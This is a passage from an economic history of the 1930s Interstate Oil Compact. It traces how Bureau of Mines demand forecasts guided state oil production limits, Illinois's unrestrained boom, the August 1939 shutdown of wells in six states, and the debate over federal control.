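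The original compact was due to expire on September 1, 1937, and any state could leave earlier on sixty days' notice. Each extension required the states to sign a new agreement and Congress to consent again. Congress also kept the right to alter, amend or repeal its consent at any time.

Other parts of the system were temporary too. In 1937 the Connally Act was about to expire, and the Texas conservation law was due to expire in 1939. The House committee that considered the act recommended extending it for only two years, partly because the compact was temporary.

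The membership changed at almost every early renewal. The table draws on the compact's history in the U.S. Congress' *Consenting to an interstate oil compact to conserve oil and gas* (1943), the 1941 list in its *Consenting to interstate oil compact to conserve oil and gas*, and, for the last row, its *Consenting to an extension and renewal of the interstate compact* (1967).

| Year | Length of consent | States in the agreement |
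|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 2 years | 6: Colorado, Illinois, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas |
| 1937 | 2 years | The same 6 |
| 1939 | 2 years | 6: Michigan joined, Illinois did not renew |
| 1941 | 2 years | 11: Illinois returned; Arkansas, Louisiana, New York and Pennsylvania joined |
| 1943 | 4 years | 8: Arkansas, Colorado, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas |
| 1967 | 2 years | 29 |

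The 1943 resolution gives a different list for 1941, with only five states, including California. This is probably a mistake, because the five are the same states that Article I named in 1935, and in July 1941 Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, spoke of eleven states in the compact.

More states joined after the 1943 agreement, and the IOGCC counts 17 members by 1945. From 1943 to 1963 Congress renewed its consent six times, for four years each time. In 1967 the states agreed on another four years, but Congress consented to only two, and not until December, after the previous consent had expired. By then the compact had 30 members, the 29 states that had signed the renewal plus Washington. California had still not joined, though by 1979 its governor was chairing the Commission.

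The eight articles stayed the same throughout. The 1967 resolution still contained the original sentence setting the compact to expire on September 1, 1937, followed by a separate agreement to extend it. It was easier to recruit thirty states because a member did not have to accept a quota or contribute to the budget, and could reject any recommendation.

### The text against the four needs

To limit output together, the states needed to agree on a total, divide it among themselves, and detect and penalise any state that exceeded its share, but the compact provided for none of this.

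The compact did not require anyone to estimate national demand or set a production total. The Commission could perhaps have recommended a total, on the ground that producing too much oil wastes some of it, but the states could have ignored it. Even a binding total for the members would have left about a third of the country's 1936 output uncontrolled.

The compact set no quotas either. Its only formula for comparing the states' output was in the weighted vote. Had the formula been used to divide production, it would have favoured states with large existing fields over states that had just found oil, much as the federal quotas under the petroleum code had.

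The compact did not require member states to report their output to one another or admit inspectors. It assigned no state a share of production, so inspectors would have had no quotas to check, though they could have checked whether a state was enforcing its laws against waste.

Under Article VII, a state that broke the compact was not financially liable to the others. In the earlier two-state example, only a penalty of more than $100,000 a day would deter State B's producers from raising output. The compact's penalty was zero, so better detection would not have helped.

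Article VII ruled out only financial liability, so one state could in theory have asked a court to order another to pass the laws it had promised. The state suing would have had to show that a "reasonable time" had passed and that the other state's laws fell outside "reasonable limits". The other state could have left the compact on sixty days' notice, probably long before the court decided, or waited for the next renewal and not signed. Illinois was not part of the 1939 agreement, owed the other members nothing, and was a member again in 1941.

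## 1935 to 1939: How federal demand forecasts guided state limits

When the Supreme Court struck down the industrial codes in May 1935, the oil states lost the federal agency that had allotted each of them a share of national output. They asked the US Bureau of Mines to keep calculating the figures. From July 1935, it issued the Bureau forecast, a nonbinding monthly estimate of demand for each state's crude oil.

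H. A. Breakey, the Bureau economist who did most of the detailed work, explained the method to a House subcommittee on November 7, 1939. He also filed tables comparing the forecasts with what each state allowed and what its producers pumped.

### Why the states wanted a federal figure

Breakey told the subcommittee that the states treated the forecasts as the findings of "an impartial authority" and followed them "more or less closely". Impartiality mattered because every state gained from a high estimate of demand for its own oil.

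Regulators had the same trouble with their own producers. One state official told Breakey that his commission used to ask each producer how much oil he was going to sell, but the answers were always too high to be useful for judging actual demand. Producers had reason to exaggerate if they thought a higher figure would win them a higher limit. A commissioner with a federal estimate could reject such claims without defending an estimate of his own.

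Breakey said that officials of the main producing states had told him they could not manage without the forecasts, but Representative Carl Mapes, a member of the subcommittee, had heard at least one state commissioner say the opposite. Breakey was defending his own work, though the forecasting took only two or three people in a division of about twenty.

The Bureau depended on the oil industry more than the word "impartial" suggests. Companies supplied its statistics voluntarily. Breakey also asked them for their own demand estimates and rechecked his calculations if his figures were out of line with theirs. He found that their estimates varied widely but usually averaged close to his own. This check could have missed an error that the whole industry shared. The Bureau was more clearly impartial between the states, since it had no stake in whether a barrel came from Texas or Oklahoma.

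The compact played a small part in this. The Compact Commission generally invited Alfred White, the head of the Bureau's petroleum economics division, to its meetings to discuss the trend of demand, though it did not produce the forecasts itself. Regulators from competing states could hear the same account of the market together.

Breakey got two dates wrong. He put the creation of the Federal Oil Conservation Board in 1928 instead of 1924, and Congress's consent to the compact in September 1935 instead of August.

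### From cars to crude oil

Breakey started by multiplying the number of vehicles on the road by the fuel each would use, as the Bureau had done under the petroleum code. Motor vehicles used about 89 percent of all gasoline, which was the most valuable product of crude oil and the largest by volume.

He counted the vehicles in use on January 1 by subtracting new cars from the year's total registrations. For each later month he added new registrations and subtracted an estimate of the cars scrapped. The scrapping figures were two years behind. They were also unreliable, because many people had stored their cars during the Depression and many states had let people drive without proper tags.

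To estimate fuel per vehicle, he started from the long-term trend, which depended mainly on how far people drove and how many miles they got from a gallon. He adjusted it first for the season and then for business conditions, which he measured with an index of production and trade from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The index ran about a month late, so he had to guess its value for the current month and the months ahead, using what he could learn from business forecasters.

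The table shows the calculation for one month, with invented numbers of roughly the right size.

| Step | Barrels a day |
|---|---:|
| 25 million vehicles, at a trend of 50,000 barrels per million vehicles | 1,250,000 |
| Adjusted for a busy season (multiplied by 1.10) | 1,375,000 |
| Adjusted for weak business (multiplied by 0.96) | 1,320,000 |
| Plus gasoline exports | 120,000 |
| Minus gasoline that refiners can take from stocks | 40,000 |
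| Minus gasoline recovered from natural gas and blended in | 80,000 |
| **Gasoline that refineries must make from crude** | **1,320,000** |
| Crude needed, at 44 barrels of gasoline per 100 of crude | 3,000,000 |
| Minus foreign crude | 100,000 |
| Plus crude exported or burned directly as fuel | 200,000 |
| **Demand for American crude** | **3,100,000** |
| **Demand for Texas crude, at 40 percent of the total** | **1,240,000** |

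The last step is a simplification. The Bureau worked district by district, as it had in 1933, and used refiners' reports to estimate which states the crude would come from. Gasoline yields also differed between districts, from around 30 to 32 percent in some to as high as 58 percent in others.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result considerably. If business is one percentage point better than Breakey expects, the country needs about 31,000 more barrels of crude a day. If refineries get 45 barrels of gasoline from 100 of crude instead of 44, it needs about 67,000 fewer. Changing the Texas share by one percentage point shifts 31,000 barrels a day between Texas and the other states.

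The largest judgment concerned stocks. Breakey thought that the 72 million barrels of gasoline in storage at the end of August 1939 were about 5 million too many. If the Bureau had assumed that refiners would use up this excess within a month, its estimate of the crude they needed would have fallen, at a 44 percent yield, by almost 380,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of national output. Spread over a year, the reduction would have been about 31,000 barrels a day.

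Until November 1936, the Bureau made a similar allowance for stocks of crude. If it expected refiners to use 3,100,000 barrels a day and to draw 60,000 of them from storage, it put required production at 3,040,000. From that November it left out changes in crude stocks, so the forecast in this example would be 3,100,000. The word "required" in the early title suited the older method. It appears in the ninth forecast, the Bureau of Mines' *Fuel oil. Forecast of motor-fuel demand and required crude-oil production by States* (1936), which came out on February 21 and covered March. The word had gone by the time of the Bureau of Mines' *Forecast of demand for crude oil, July-Nov. 1947* (1947).

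White told the House subcommittee that the Bureau now estimated demand without indicating how much of it should come from storage and how much from wells. He regarded running down stocks as a policy decision for whoever had authority over oil. The states could judge stocks against a 1936 Bureau survey, which had concluded that the country needed between 205 million and 250 million barrels of refinable crude in storage.

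The forecasting method was based on gasoline, which made other fuels hard to account for. By 1939 refiners were turning about 13 percent of their crude into light heating oils, which had been a minor product ten or fifteen years earlier. In winter they refined more crude to meet demand for heating oil and ended up with more gasoline than drivers wanted. Breakey allowed for this by assuming a lower gasoline yield and a rise in gasoline stocks.

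### How good the estimates were

Swanson had expected in 1933 to miss actual demand by no more than a quarter of one percent, but Breakey expected a much larger error. He calculated that about two-thirds of gasoline demand estimates would come within 3 percent of actual demand and about 95 percent within 6 percent, which he called an approximation. These figures may have been optimistic, because he based them on a statistical relationship between demand and past business conditions, while a real forecast had to guess future conditions.

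A forecast error of 3 percent was about 100,000 barrels of crude a day in 1937, nearly as much as New Mexico's entire output. A state that exceeded its forecast by 2 or 3 percent in one month was therefore not necessarily producing too much, but an excess of 20 percent over a year was much harder to attribute to forecast error.

Part of the error came from how the Bureau measured demand. It counted gasoline as it left refineries, pipelines and large marine terminals, and had no figures for the tanks of dealers and filling stations. Before a tax increase, dealers filled their tanks, and measured demand jumped even though people weren't driving more. When prices were falling, dealers let their tanks run down. Breakey could make some allowance for a tax change that he knew was coming, but not for bad weather or a price war.

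His estimates also tended to lag because they relied on recent statistics, so they were likely to be low when demand was rising and high when it was falling. In February 1937, Ernest Thompson, a Texas railroad commissioner who also chaired the Compact Commission, suggested in testimony to the Senate Committee on Finance that the Bureau had not caught up with the growth in demand. Texas was then allowing far more oil than the forecast, so the argument suited him, but the record for 1936 supports it.

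National output in 1936 exceeded the forecasts by about 70 million barrels. If the forecasts had been right, much of that oil should have gone into storage. Instead, stocks of crude and refined oil together fell by 22.7 million barrels. The Bureau was still allowing for withdrawals of crude from storage in most of those months, but probably not for enough to explain the difference, so its estimates were probably too low. In 1937, output exceeded the forecasts by about 59 million barrels and stocks rose by 45.8 million, so the states had less reason to blame the Bureau's estimates.

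Breakey also found no relation between the price of gasoline and the amount people used, within the range of recent prices. This supports the states' claim that motorists bought much the same amount whatever it cost. But the finding covers only the prices the system had produced, and the average yearly price of crude had stayed between 97 cents and $1.18 since 1934. Breakey thought a larger rise in the price of gasoline would make people drive less or choose smaller engines.

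It also did not resolve the objection Marshall and Meyers had raised in 1933, that cheap crude attracts buyers other than motorists. White told the subcommittee that if prices were too low, more oil would go to uses where it competed with coal. He also agreed that limits on production would affect the price. The Bureau never published a target price, but its statistics came from a market in which crude sold for about a dollar, and a state that held output to the forecast helped keep the price there.

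### From the forecast to the well

The Oklahoma Supreme Court case *Peppers Ref. Co. v. Corp* (1947) shows how a state turned the forecast into limits for particular fields and wells. The example dates from 1946, but the state's Corporation Commission had been holding monthly hearings of this kind since a 1933 law.

The limit for February 1946 was 388,000 barrels a day. On February 7 the Commission's conservation officer, Walter Pound, wrote to producers and buyers that stocks of crude and gasoline were rising fast and that a cut would be advisable. On February 19 the Bureau telegraphed a forecast of 360,000 barrels a day for March.

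Oklahoma law let the Commission accept nominations from buyers. About 20 of the roughly 50 companies that bought crude in the state came to the hearing, and 13 testified that they would buy as much in March as in February. The Commission also received nine letters and telegrams urging it to follow the Bureau.

Pound sided with the Bureau. He warned that without a cut the state might soon have to close all its wells, as it had done once, and that many stripper wells would not survive. He recommended 164,525 barrels a day from the pools under prorationing and 195,000 from other areas. The Commission adopted the total of 359,525 barrels, 475 below the forecast.

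The Commission then had to decide which fields would produce less. It cut one pool in Oklahoma City by 20 percent. In a pool at Cement, it reduced the limit for each well from 300 barrels a day to 100. If the areas outside prorationing kept up their February output, the prorated pools had to cut theirs by about 15 percent to reduce the state's total by 7 percent.

Two companies appealed, arguing that market demand meant the oil that buyers were willing to take, whatever the Bureau or the Commission thought reasonable. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the Commission could also consider what consumers would reasonably need and how much oil was already in storage, so the state did not have to allow production just because buyers wanted more oil to store. But the court upheld only part of the order. It required the Commission to show that any unequal treatment of a pool helped prevent waste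 or protect owners' rights, and forbade it to discriminate unreasonably between pools. The ruling gave a state a stronger legal basis for using the forecast to set its total than for dividing that total as it liked.

In New Mexico, the state commission issued a monthly order that set an allowable for every field. Glenn Staley, the proration umpire in Lea County, described how his office applied these orders in the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission's *Hearing Before the Oil Conservation Commission of the State of New Mexico* (1939). The office used a formula approved by the commission to divide each field's allowable among its wells, then sent a schedule to producers, buyers and pipeline companies, who all treated it as permission to produce and move the oil.

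Texas used different formulas in different fields. Thompson told the Senate Committee on Finance that a well's daily limit in East Texas was 2.32 percent of what it could produce in one hour, so a well capable of a thousand barrels an hour could produce about 23 barrels a day. The best wells got about 30 barrels and the poorest about 20. Some 23,000 wells shared an allowable of 450,000 barrels a day, an average of just under 20 each.

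Thompson could justify the East Texas figure without relying on demand. Water pushed the oil towards the wells, and the pressure held only if producers took out oil no faster than water could replace it. When the field produced 680,000 barrels a day, the pressure fell from 1,240 pounds to 1,201 in a month. In a later 30-day period, at about 450,000 barrels a day, it rose slightly. With these measurements, the Railroad Commission could defend its orders in federal court as a way to prevent physical waste, although the limit also kept a great deal of cheap oil off the market.

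Rogatz and McCue (1940) reported in *Oil and Gas Development in the Texas Panhandle for the Year 1939* that Panhandle wells could have produced 1,344,677 barrels a day in early December 1939. The Railroad Commission allowed 130,527, just under 10 percent of that.

The Commission could also lower output by closing wells on certain days. On the Texas Gulf Coast in 1938, wells had to stay shut for 71 days, so a well with a limit of 100 barrels a day could average only about 80 over the year. The next year, according to *Oil and Gas Production on the Texas Gulf Coast during 1939*, the Commission allowed only 252 days of production. Yet the region's output rose by 8 percent, because producers pumped about a quarter more on each open day. The number of closing days is therefore a poor measure of how much a state restricted output unless the daily limits are also known.

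### What the states allowed and what they produced

Comparing a state's output with its allowable shows whether producers kept to the state's limit, while comparing it with the Bureau forecast shows whether the state produced the amount that the Bureau expected buyers to need. The table gives the averages for 1936 in thousands of barrels a day. The figures are the Bureau's, except for the row for other states, which is the national total minus the six named states.

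| State | Forecast | Allowable | Output | Output minus allowable | Output minus forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas | 1,113 | 1,170 | 1,168 | -2 | +55 |
| Oklahoma | 540 | 536 | 564 | +28 | +24 |
| California | 541 | 551 | 587 | +36 | +46 |
| Louisiana | 174 | 214 | 220 | +6 | +46 |
| Kansas | 151 | 150 | 159 | +9 | +8 |
| New Mexico | 68 | 75 | 74 | -1 | +6 |
| Other states | 227 | | 233 | | +6 |
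| **United States** | **2,814** | | **3,005** | | **+191** |

Texas producers kept almost exactly to the state's limit, which the Railroad Commission had chosen to set 5 percent above the Bureau's forecast of demand. The Connally Act did not apply to the excess because it was legal under Texas law. The producers' compliance is still impressive, given that the state's largest field had produced about twice its limit in early 1933. The output figures could miss oil that producers hid, but Thompson reported in early 1937 that hot oil had almost disappeared.

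Oklahoma adopted the forecast much more readily. In at least seven months of 1936, its allowable matched the Bureau's figure to the nearest thousand barrels. Its producers then pumped about 5 percent more than the allowable. In California, a committee of producers set the limits. It chose a figure only 10,000 barrels a day above the forecast, but output exceeded that figure by 36,000.

Louisiana's regulators departed furthest from the Bureau's forecast, setting their limit 23 percent above it. Output ended up 26 percent above the forecast. Louisiana exceeded its forecast by as many barrels as California did, although it produced well under half as much oil.

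Output above an allowable was not always illegal. In New Mexico, a producer whose well fell short in one month could ask to make up the difference later. Staley told the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission that wells fell short when they were under repair or when pipelines could not take all their oil. In April 1938, Shell had trouble at a refinery and cut its purchases from all its wells in the state by 20 percent. Producers fell about 750,000 barrels short and were making this up in 1939 at ten extra barrels a day per well. Oklahoma also let some producers make up past shortfalls. The Bureau's tables for 1937 and 1938 leave such oil out of Oklahoma's allowable, so they probably understate how well its producers complied in those years.

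These arrangements also slowed enforcement. Pipeline companies had to correct their figures and producers had to file sworn reports, so Staley's office could not finish checking a month's output until about two months later. By then the state had set two more monthly limits.

The next table covers Louisiana and the country over four years, again in thousands of barrels a day. For the first half of 1935, the forecast column contains the binding allotments made under the petroleum code. The national forecast for 1938 is the sum of the state figures.

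| Year | Louisiana forecast | Louisiana allowable | Louisiana output | US forecast | US output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1935 | 120 | 150 | 138 | 2,569 | 2,730 |
| 1936 | 174 | 214 | 220 | 2,814 | 3,005 |
| 1937 | 244 | 251 | 249 | 3,344 | 3,505 |
| 1938 | 248 | 251 | 261 | 3,383 | 3,327 |

The country produced 6 percent more oil than the forecast in 1935, 7 percent more in 1936 and 5 percent more in 1937, but almost 2 percent less in 1938. The change in the treatment of crude stocks partly explains this. From November 1936, a state could produce less than its forecast and still leave buyers with enough oil, because they could draw on storage.

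Texas went from allowing well above the federal forecast to allowing less than it. In January 1937 the state allowed 1,296,000 barrels a day, against a forecast of 1,176,000. In 1938 it allowed an average of 1,314,000, against a forecast of 1,355,000, and its producers pumped 1,304,000. Oklahoma cut more deeply for its size. Its 1938 forecast was 529,000 barrels a day, but it allowed an average of 450,000 and its producers pumped 479,000.

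Texas and Oklahoma had reasons to cut output. Stocks had grown in 1937, and total demand for oil fell by about 1 percent in 1938. But other states faced the same market, and several produced more than the Bureau had forecast for them. California exceeded its forecast by 31,000 barrels a day, Illinois by 22,000 and Louisiana by 13,000. National output came in below the forecast largely because Texas and Oklahoma together produced about 100,000 barrels a day less than their forecasts.

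### Whether a forecast could act as a quota

William Cole, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked Breakey how the Bureau decided to "cut this pie" among the states. When Cole spoke of the Bureau allocating oil to a state, Breakey objected to the word. He said the Bureau merely estimated the demand for each state's oil and did not consider how much the state could produce.

In practice the estimate partly served as a quota. Every month the Bureau gave the states a total for the whole market and a way to divide it, both of which they had needed. Its figures covered the compact's members and also California, which had not joined. No governor had to propose a share for his own state or accept one proposed by a rival. Oklahoma regularly copied the Bureau's figure for the state, which shows that a regulator could treat the estimate as a limit without being legally required to.

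Adopting the figure separately also had a legal advantage. The compact disclaimed price fixing, so its members would have found an open agreement on shares hard to defend. If Oklahoma and Kansas read the same telegram and issued separate orders under their own laws, they could limit output together without making an agreement.

The forecasts also let anyone see how far a state's output exceeded its forecast. In 1936, Louisiana was 26 percent over and New Mexico was 9 percent over. Louisiana could still say that it was only meeting the demand for its oil, but it now had to argue that the Bureau was wrong.

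Sometimes that argument was good, and the Bureau's forecasts tended to reflect it eventually. Breakey estimated each state's share from refiners' reports of where they had been getting their crude. If refiners switched to Louisiana oil, the reports showed it and the state's forecast went up. It rose from 133,000 barrels a day in January 1936 to 205,000 by the end of the year. In 1937 it averaged 244,000, and Louisiana's output was only 2 percent above it. The gap had closed because the forecast rose, not because Louisiana cut its output.

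This method made sense for a forecast, because refiners were buying more oil from Louisiana and an accurate estimate of demand had to reflect that. But it was seriously flawed as a way to set quotas, because a state could raise its future share by exceeding its current one, while a state that held back risked losing share. Between 1936 and 1938, Oklahoma's share of the national forecast fell from 19.2 percent to 15.6 percent, while Louisiana's rose from 6.2 percent to 7.3 percent. Oklahoma's older fields may explain much of its decline. The figures therefore do not prove that Oklahoma lost customers by holding back, but they do show that the Bureau did not protect it from losing them.

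A fixed formula would have had the opposite fault. If the Bureau had held each state to its 1935 share, Louisiana would have had to leave newly found oil in the ground while older fields elsewhere kept their customers, and it would have had good reason to ignore the forecasts. The Bureau kept its figures believable by adjusting them to follow the trade after a delay. Between adjustments, the states still had a benchmark for judging one another's output for a few months at a time.

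The forecasts carried no penalty for exceeding them, and the Connally Act enforced only the limits a state had set for itself. The other states could tolerate the extra oil, as Texas and Oklahoma did in 1938, only while the amount was small enough for them to offset. In 1939 Illinois was producing far more than its forecast.

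## 1937 to 1945: States that did not hold back, and the threat of federal control

In 1936 Illinois produced about 12,000 barrels of oil a day, too little to affect other states. By September 1939 it was producing 348,000. It had ratified the compact but had no prorationing law. Illinois had become a holdout, a jurisdiction that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself.

### The Illinois boom

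Geologists at the Pure Oil Company found signs of oil in southern Illinois, and other operators realized this early in 1937, when Pure began buying leases. The fields lay in a poor farming region but close to pipelines and railroads. By the spring of 1940, according to Time, Illinois was producing around 430,000 barrels a day, slightly more than Oklahoma.

The table gives the forecast and the output, in barrels a day, for five months of 1939. Representative Cole read the figures at a hearing that November, and the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce printed the hearing.

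| Month, 1939 | Forecast for Illinois | Output | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 86,100 | 143,400 | 67% |
| February | 102,500 | 162,700 | 59% |
| July | 187,400 | 281,800 | 50% |
| August | 201,900 | 317,800 | 57% |
| September | 248,700 | 348,000 | 40% |

Over the first nine months the excess ranged from 21 to 67 percent and averaged about 40 percent. Breakey calculated that if every state had done the same, the country would have produced almost 1.5 million barrels a day too much. The forecast nearly tripled between January and September, as the Bureau adjusted it to follow refiners' purchases.

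Its producers had little reason to cut back. To keep to the September forecast, they would have had to sell 99,300 fewer barrels a day, and their revenue would have fallen unless the price rose by 40 percent. Yet their cut would have removed less than 3 percent of the oil American refineries were using, and producers elsewhere could have replaced it. Waiting would have saved some pumping costs and left oil for later, but under the rule of capture a neighbour might have pumped that oil first.

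Local politics also discouraged prorationing. Representative Edward Kelly of Illinois cited a newspaper report that landowners in the state deeply opposed it. They would accept reasonable conservation measures, but they did not want the major oil companies to dictate them. A farmer who had just begun to receive royalties was unlikely to give up part of them to support the price of Texas oil.

Four years after ratifying the compact, Illinois still had no conservation law of the kind it had promised, according to Ickes. It faced no penalty, and its membership lapsed when the term ended on September 1, 1939.

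The other states could do little about Illinois's output. The Connally Act did not apply, because Illinois producers were breaking no state law. Texas and Oklahoma could cut their own output to compensate, as they had in 1938, but doing so supported the price that Illinois producers received.

They were also losing customers. Brownfield (1940), in *Oil and Gas Developments in Oklahoma in 1939*, reports that crude shipments from Kansas and Oklahoma to the Northeast fell from 397,000 barrels a day in 1938 to 314,000 in 1939. He blamed Illinois and thought Oklahoma had suffered most. In November 1939 two Texas commissioners went to Washington to ask the Bureau to raise their state's forecast by 400,000 barrels a day, more than Illinois's entire output. Ickes replied that other states would then probably want proportionate increases. Cole took the request as a sign that Texas still respected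 the forecasts, but it also suggests that Texas was no longer content with its share.

Ickes predicted that Illinois, his home state, would favour conservation once its easy oil had run out and a new field elsewhere had begun to compete with it. By the spring of 1940 geologists thought Illinois production had peaked. In 1941 the state passed a conservation law and rejoined the compact. The timing fits the prediction, although the war in Europe and the possibility of federal regulation may also have influenced the legislature. The law addressed physical waste but, unlike the limits in Texas and Oklahoma, did not tie output to market demand.

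### California's voluntary limits

California was also outside the compact and had no prorationing law, but it caused much less trouble. An industry body, the Central Committee of California Oil Producers, set a statewide output limit and relied on companies to follow it. The table compares that limit with the federal forecast and actual output, in thousands of barrels a day. The 1935 forecast includes six months of allotments under the petroleum code.

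| Year | Federal forecast | Committee's limit | Output | Output above forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1935 | 500 | 527 | 569 | 14% |
| 1936 | 541 | 551 | 587 | 9% |
| 1937 | 610 | 603 | 653 | 7% |
| 1938 | 653 | 642 | 684 | 5% |

The committee set its limits closer to the Bureau's forecast over time, and in 1937 and 1938 it set them below the forecast. But producers exceeded the committee's limit by 36,000 to 50,000 barrels a day in each of these years. The voluntary committee could get most companies to cooperate, but it had no state power to compel the rest.

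California stayed much closer to its forecasts than Illinois did, probably because its large, established industry had been running voluntary plans since the early 1930s. Illinois had a rush of new wells, and its producers had no habit of voluntary planning.

Voters' resistance to conservation laws probably kept California from ratifying the compact, and on November 7, 1939, they rejected another such measure. Ickes had supported it, and California cartoonists and editorial writers called him a dictator, although the state would have done the regulating. Schurman and Sabin (2003), in *Public Policy, Oil Production, and Energy Consumption in Twentieth-Century California*, argue more generally that fights in the legislature and the courts shaped the state's oil industry, contrary to the common view that free markets did.

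### The August 1939 shutdown

On August 10, 1939, the Sinclair-Prairie company cut the price it paid for crude in Texas, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Kansas by 20 cents a barrel. The next day Humble Oil, which bought 251,000 barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico, cut its prices by an average of 18.5 cents.

Humble defended itself in a paid statement in The Jacksboro Gazette (1939). It said that about 668,000 barrels a day were selling below its old prices, including 300,000 from Illinois, and that it had lost 10,000 barrels a day of business to Illinois crude since April. It mainly blamed "the flood of oil from Illinois and Louisiana". Alf Landon, the former governor of Kansas, blamed "ruthless and arrogant big business", according to the Press Association's *Closing of Oil Wells*.

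Texas acted first, when its Railroad Commission ordered every oil well in the state to close for fifteen days from August 15. The Gisborne Herald's *Oil Wells to Close* (1939) put the number at 87,000. Oklahoma, Kansas and Arkansas followed. New Mexico's commission signed an order late on August 16 that closed the state's wells from the next morning until September 1. Louisiana's governor announced a closure from August 18. The six states together had more than 140,000 wells.

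The shutdown cut national output to 1,423,000 barrels a day in the week ending August 26. Refineries used 3,475,000 barrels a day, so about two million a day had to come out of storage. O. D. Crites, who managed Shell's crude oil department, gave these figures at a hearing of the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission on August 31. He estimated that crude stocks, which had been 267.5 million barrels on August 12, might already be down to about 240 million or slightly less, which he considered close to the safe minimum. Gasoline stocks had fallen only as much as they normally did in summer, because refineries had kept running. Crites recommended reopening the wells at a reduced rate, and the commission let the shutdown end the next morning.

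The price cut did not last. A small refiner that bought 3,500 barrels a day had already raised its price by August 17, according to U.P.A.'s *Closing Down of Oil Wells*. Brownfield reports that most major buyers did not match the reduction and that the company that started it withdrew it. At least one large buyer, Humble, did match it at first. The shutdown was probably the main reason for the reversal, though the outbreak of war in Europe on September 1 may have discouraged buyers from trying again.

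Illinois kept pumping during the shutdown. Its output rose by 36,000 barrels a day between July and August, while the other states gave up two weeks of sales to restore the price. Illinois continued to put pressure on the market afterward, and in the spring of 1940 Texas was cutting its allowable again. By then gasoline stocks had reached about 102 million barrels. Illinois was only part of the cause. *Time* also cited lost exports and a long winter, in which refiners had made extra gasoline as a by-product of heating oil.

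The states said they were preventing waste. Texas cited the need to inspect storage and test well pressures. The New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission's *Emergency Order No. 196* (1939) referred only to waste arising from "the unstable condition of the petroleum industry". Oklahoma wanted to stop low prices from forcing owners to abandon stripper wells, which was the most plausible of the conservation arguments. But the timing leaves little doubt that the states acted because of the price cut. Ickes told the House subcommittee that they had misused a conservation measure to affect the price. During the shutdown, he had warned publicly that the government might have to use section 4 of the Connally Act, which let the President suspend the ban on hot oil if supplies ran short.

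### What the Compact Commission contributed

Brownfield writes that Oklahoma closed its wells "in collaboration with other members of the Interstate Oil Compact Commission". This is partly right, but the six states that closed their wells were not the same as the states in the compact. Arkansas and Louisiana closed theirs although they did not join the compact until 1941. Colorado and Michigan, which had signed the 1939 renewal, were not among the six. Each of the six states issued its own order under its own law.

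The officials were in close touch, however. The New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission's *Correspondence* (1939) shows regulators exchanging copies of their orders within days. On August 18 Ernest Thompson, signing as both chairman of the Compact Commission and a member of the Texas commission, telegraphed New Mexico's governor to deny rumours that Texas was quietly letting ordinary wells operate. He said Texas exempted only wells that water would ruin if they closed, and wells that supplied gas to households with no other ready source.

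The telegram was useful because no state wanted to lose sales while Texas cheated. But Thompson offered only his assurance, and the compact gave New Mexico no right to send inspectors. A few days later, New Mexico authorised two of its own officials to approve exceptions.

Robert Hardwicke, a Fort Worth lawyer, attended a meeting of the Texas commission on August 28 and found that its members and the compact's members were very interested in prices. He wondered how the compact's members felt when they read its disclaimer of price fixing. Carl Livingston, the attorney for New Mexico's commission, replied that his state's law treated production beyond reasonable market demand as waste. On that view, New Mexico could limit production to demand despite the disclaimer.

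The Compact Commission therefore helped mainly by getting regulators to know and trust one another. It could not order a shutdown, and states that wanted one could act without it.

### The Cole bill

Congress was already considering a federal alternative. On July 22, 1939, less than three weeks before the price cut, Roosevelt wrote to the chairman of the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce. He said that state regulation had made progress but had not ended waste, and that oil's importance to national defence justified an act of Congress. Cole introduced the bill, H.R. 7372, four days later.

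The bill would have created an Office of Petroleum Conservation in the Department of the Interior. Its commissioner could investigate any oil field in the country, including the spacing of its wells, falling pressure and the amount of gas produced with each barrel. If he found avoidable waste, he could issue regulations after a hearing in the federal court district where the field lay, and enforce them in federal court. Federal rules would override conflicting state rules. A council of nine state officials, six producers and three academics would meet federal officials every year but could only advise them.

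Ickes argued that state laws were not enough because states applied them unevenly. His best example was the Moore pool in Oklahoma. By September 1937 producers had taken about 15 percent of its recoverable oil but had used up 55 percent of the pressure. The state limited them to 4,000 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil, but over the next year many wells broke the limit and the pressure fell by another third. In southern Louisiana, 123 wells averaged about 10,000 cubic feet of gas per barrel in July 1939, five times the general maximum in Texas.

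Ickes also said he knew of no specific joint recommendation or action by the compact's members to prevent physical waste. He wanted more power for his own department, but the charge was still awkward for the compact, because preventing physical waste was its only stated purpose.

He was less clear about whether the bill would limit total output. In his prepared statement, he said it would not let the government restrict production to match demand. Under questioning, he said the government did not propose to limit output except in places like Illinois, which was producing more than it should compared with states that limited themselves. The bill's text fits his prepared statement better. Federal engineers could have made Illinois producers stop wasting gas, which would probably have reduced output for a time. But if the producers had then pumped efficiently, the bill would have given the government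 no obvious way to hold them to a share of the market.

State representatives objected that the federal government would take over a state responsibility. They had made a similar objection to an earlier bill, and Congress had compromised with the Connally Act, which helped states enforce their own rules. Hayes McCoy, a lawyer for the Cities Service oil company, expanded on the objection in a letter to the New Mexico Oil Conservation Commission. He argued that if Congress could regulate oil wells because oil crossed state lines, it could regulate wheat, cattle and almost every other business. He also suspected that the federal government would never give the power back.

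The objection was strongest for states that already had working conservation laws and weaker for Illinois, whose output affected producers in other states who had no vote there. Frank Phillips, an oil producer who opposed the Cole bill, proposed a narrower solution. States with conservation laws, such as Texas and Oklahoma, would keep their powers, and a federal agency would regulate production only in states without them. The agency could also bar oil produced illegally in those states from interstate commerce. Ickes wanted more, because he thought the Cole bill would be just as urgent if every state had a conservation law.

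Congress never passed the Cole bill.

### Whether fear of federal control held the states together

Fear of federal control had helped produce the compact in 1935, and that fear remained. McCoy worried in September 1939 that the shutdown had given supporters of federal regulation the momentum they needed. Some states that joined in 1941 may have wanted to show Congress that states could manage oil themselves, though joining required little of them.

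The events of 1939 suggest that fear of federal control had limited influence on what states did. Illinois let its membership lapse five weeks after Cole introduced his bill. California's voters rejected a state law while Congress was considering a federal one. The six states that closed their wells invited accusations of price fixing, the charge most likely to help Ickes. If avoiding federal control had been their main concern, they would probably have chosen a less dramatic response.

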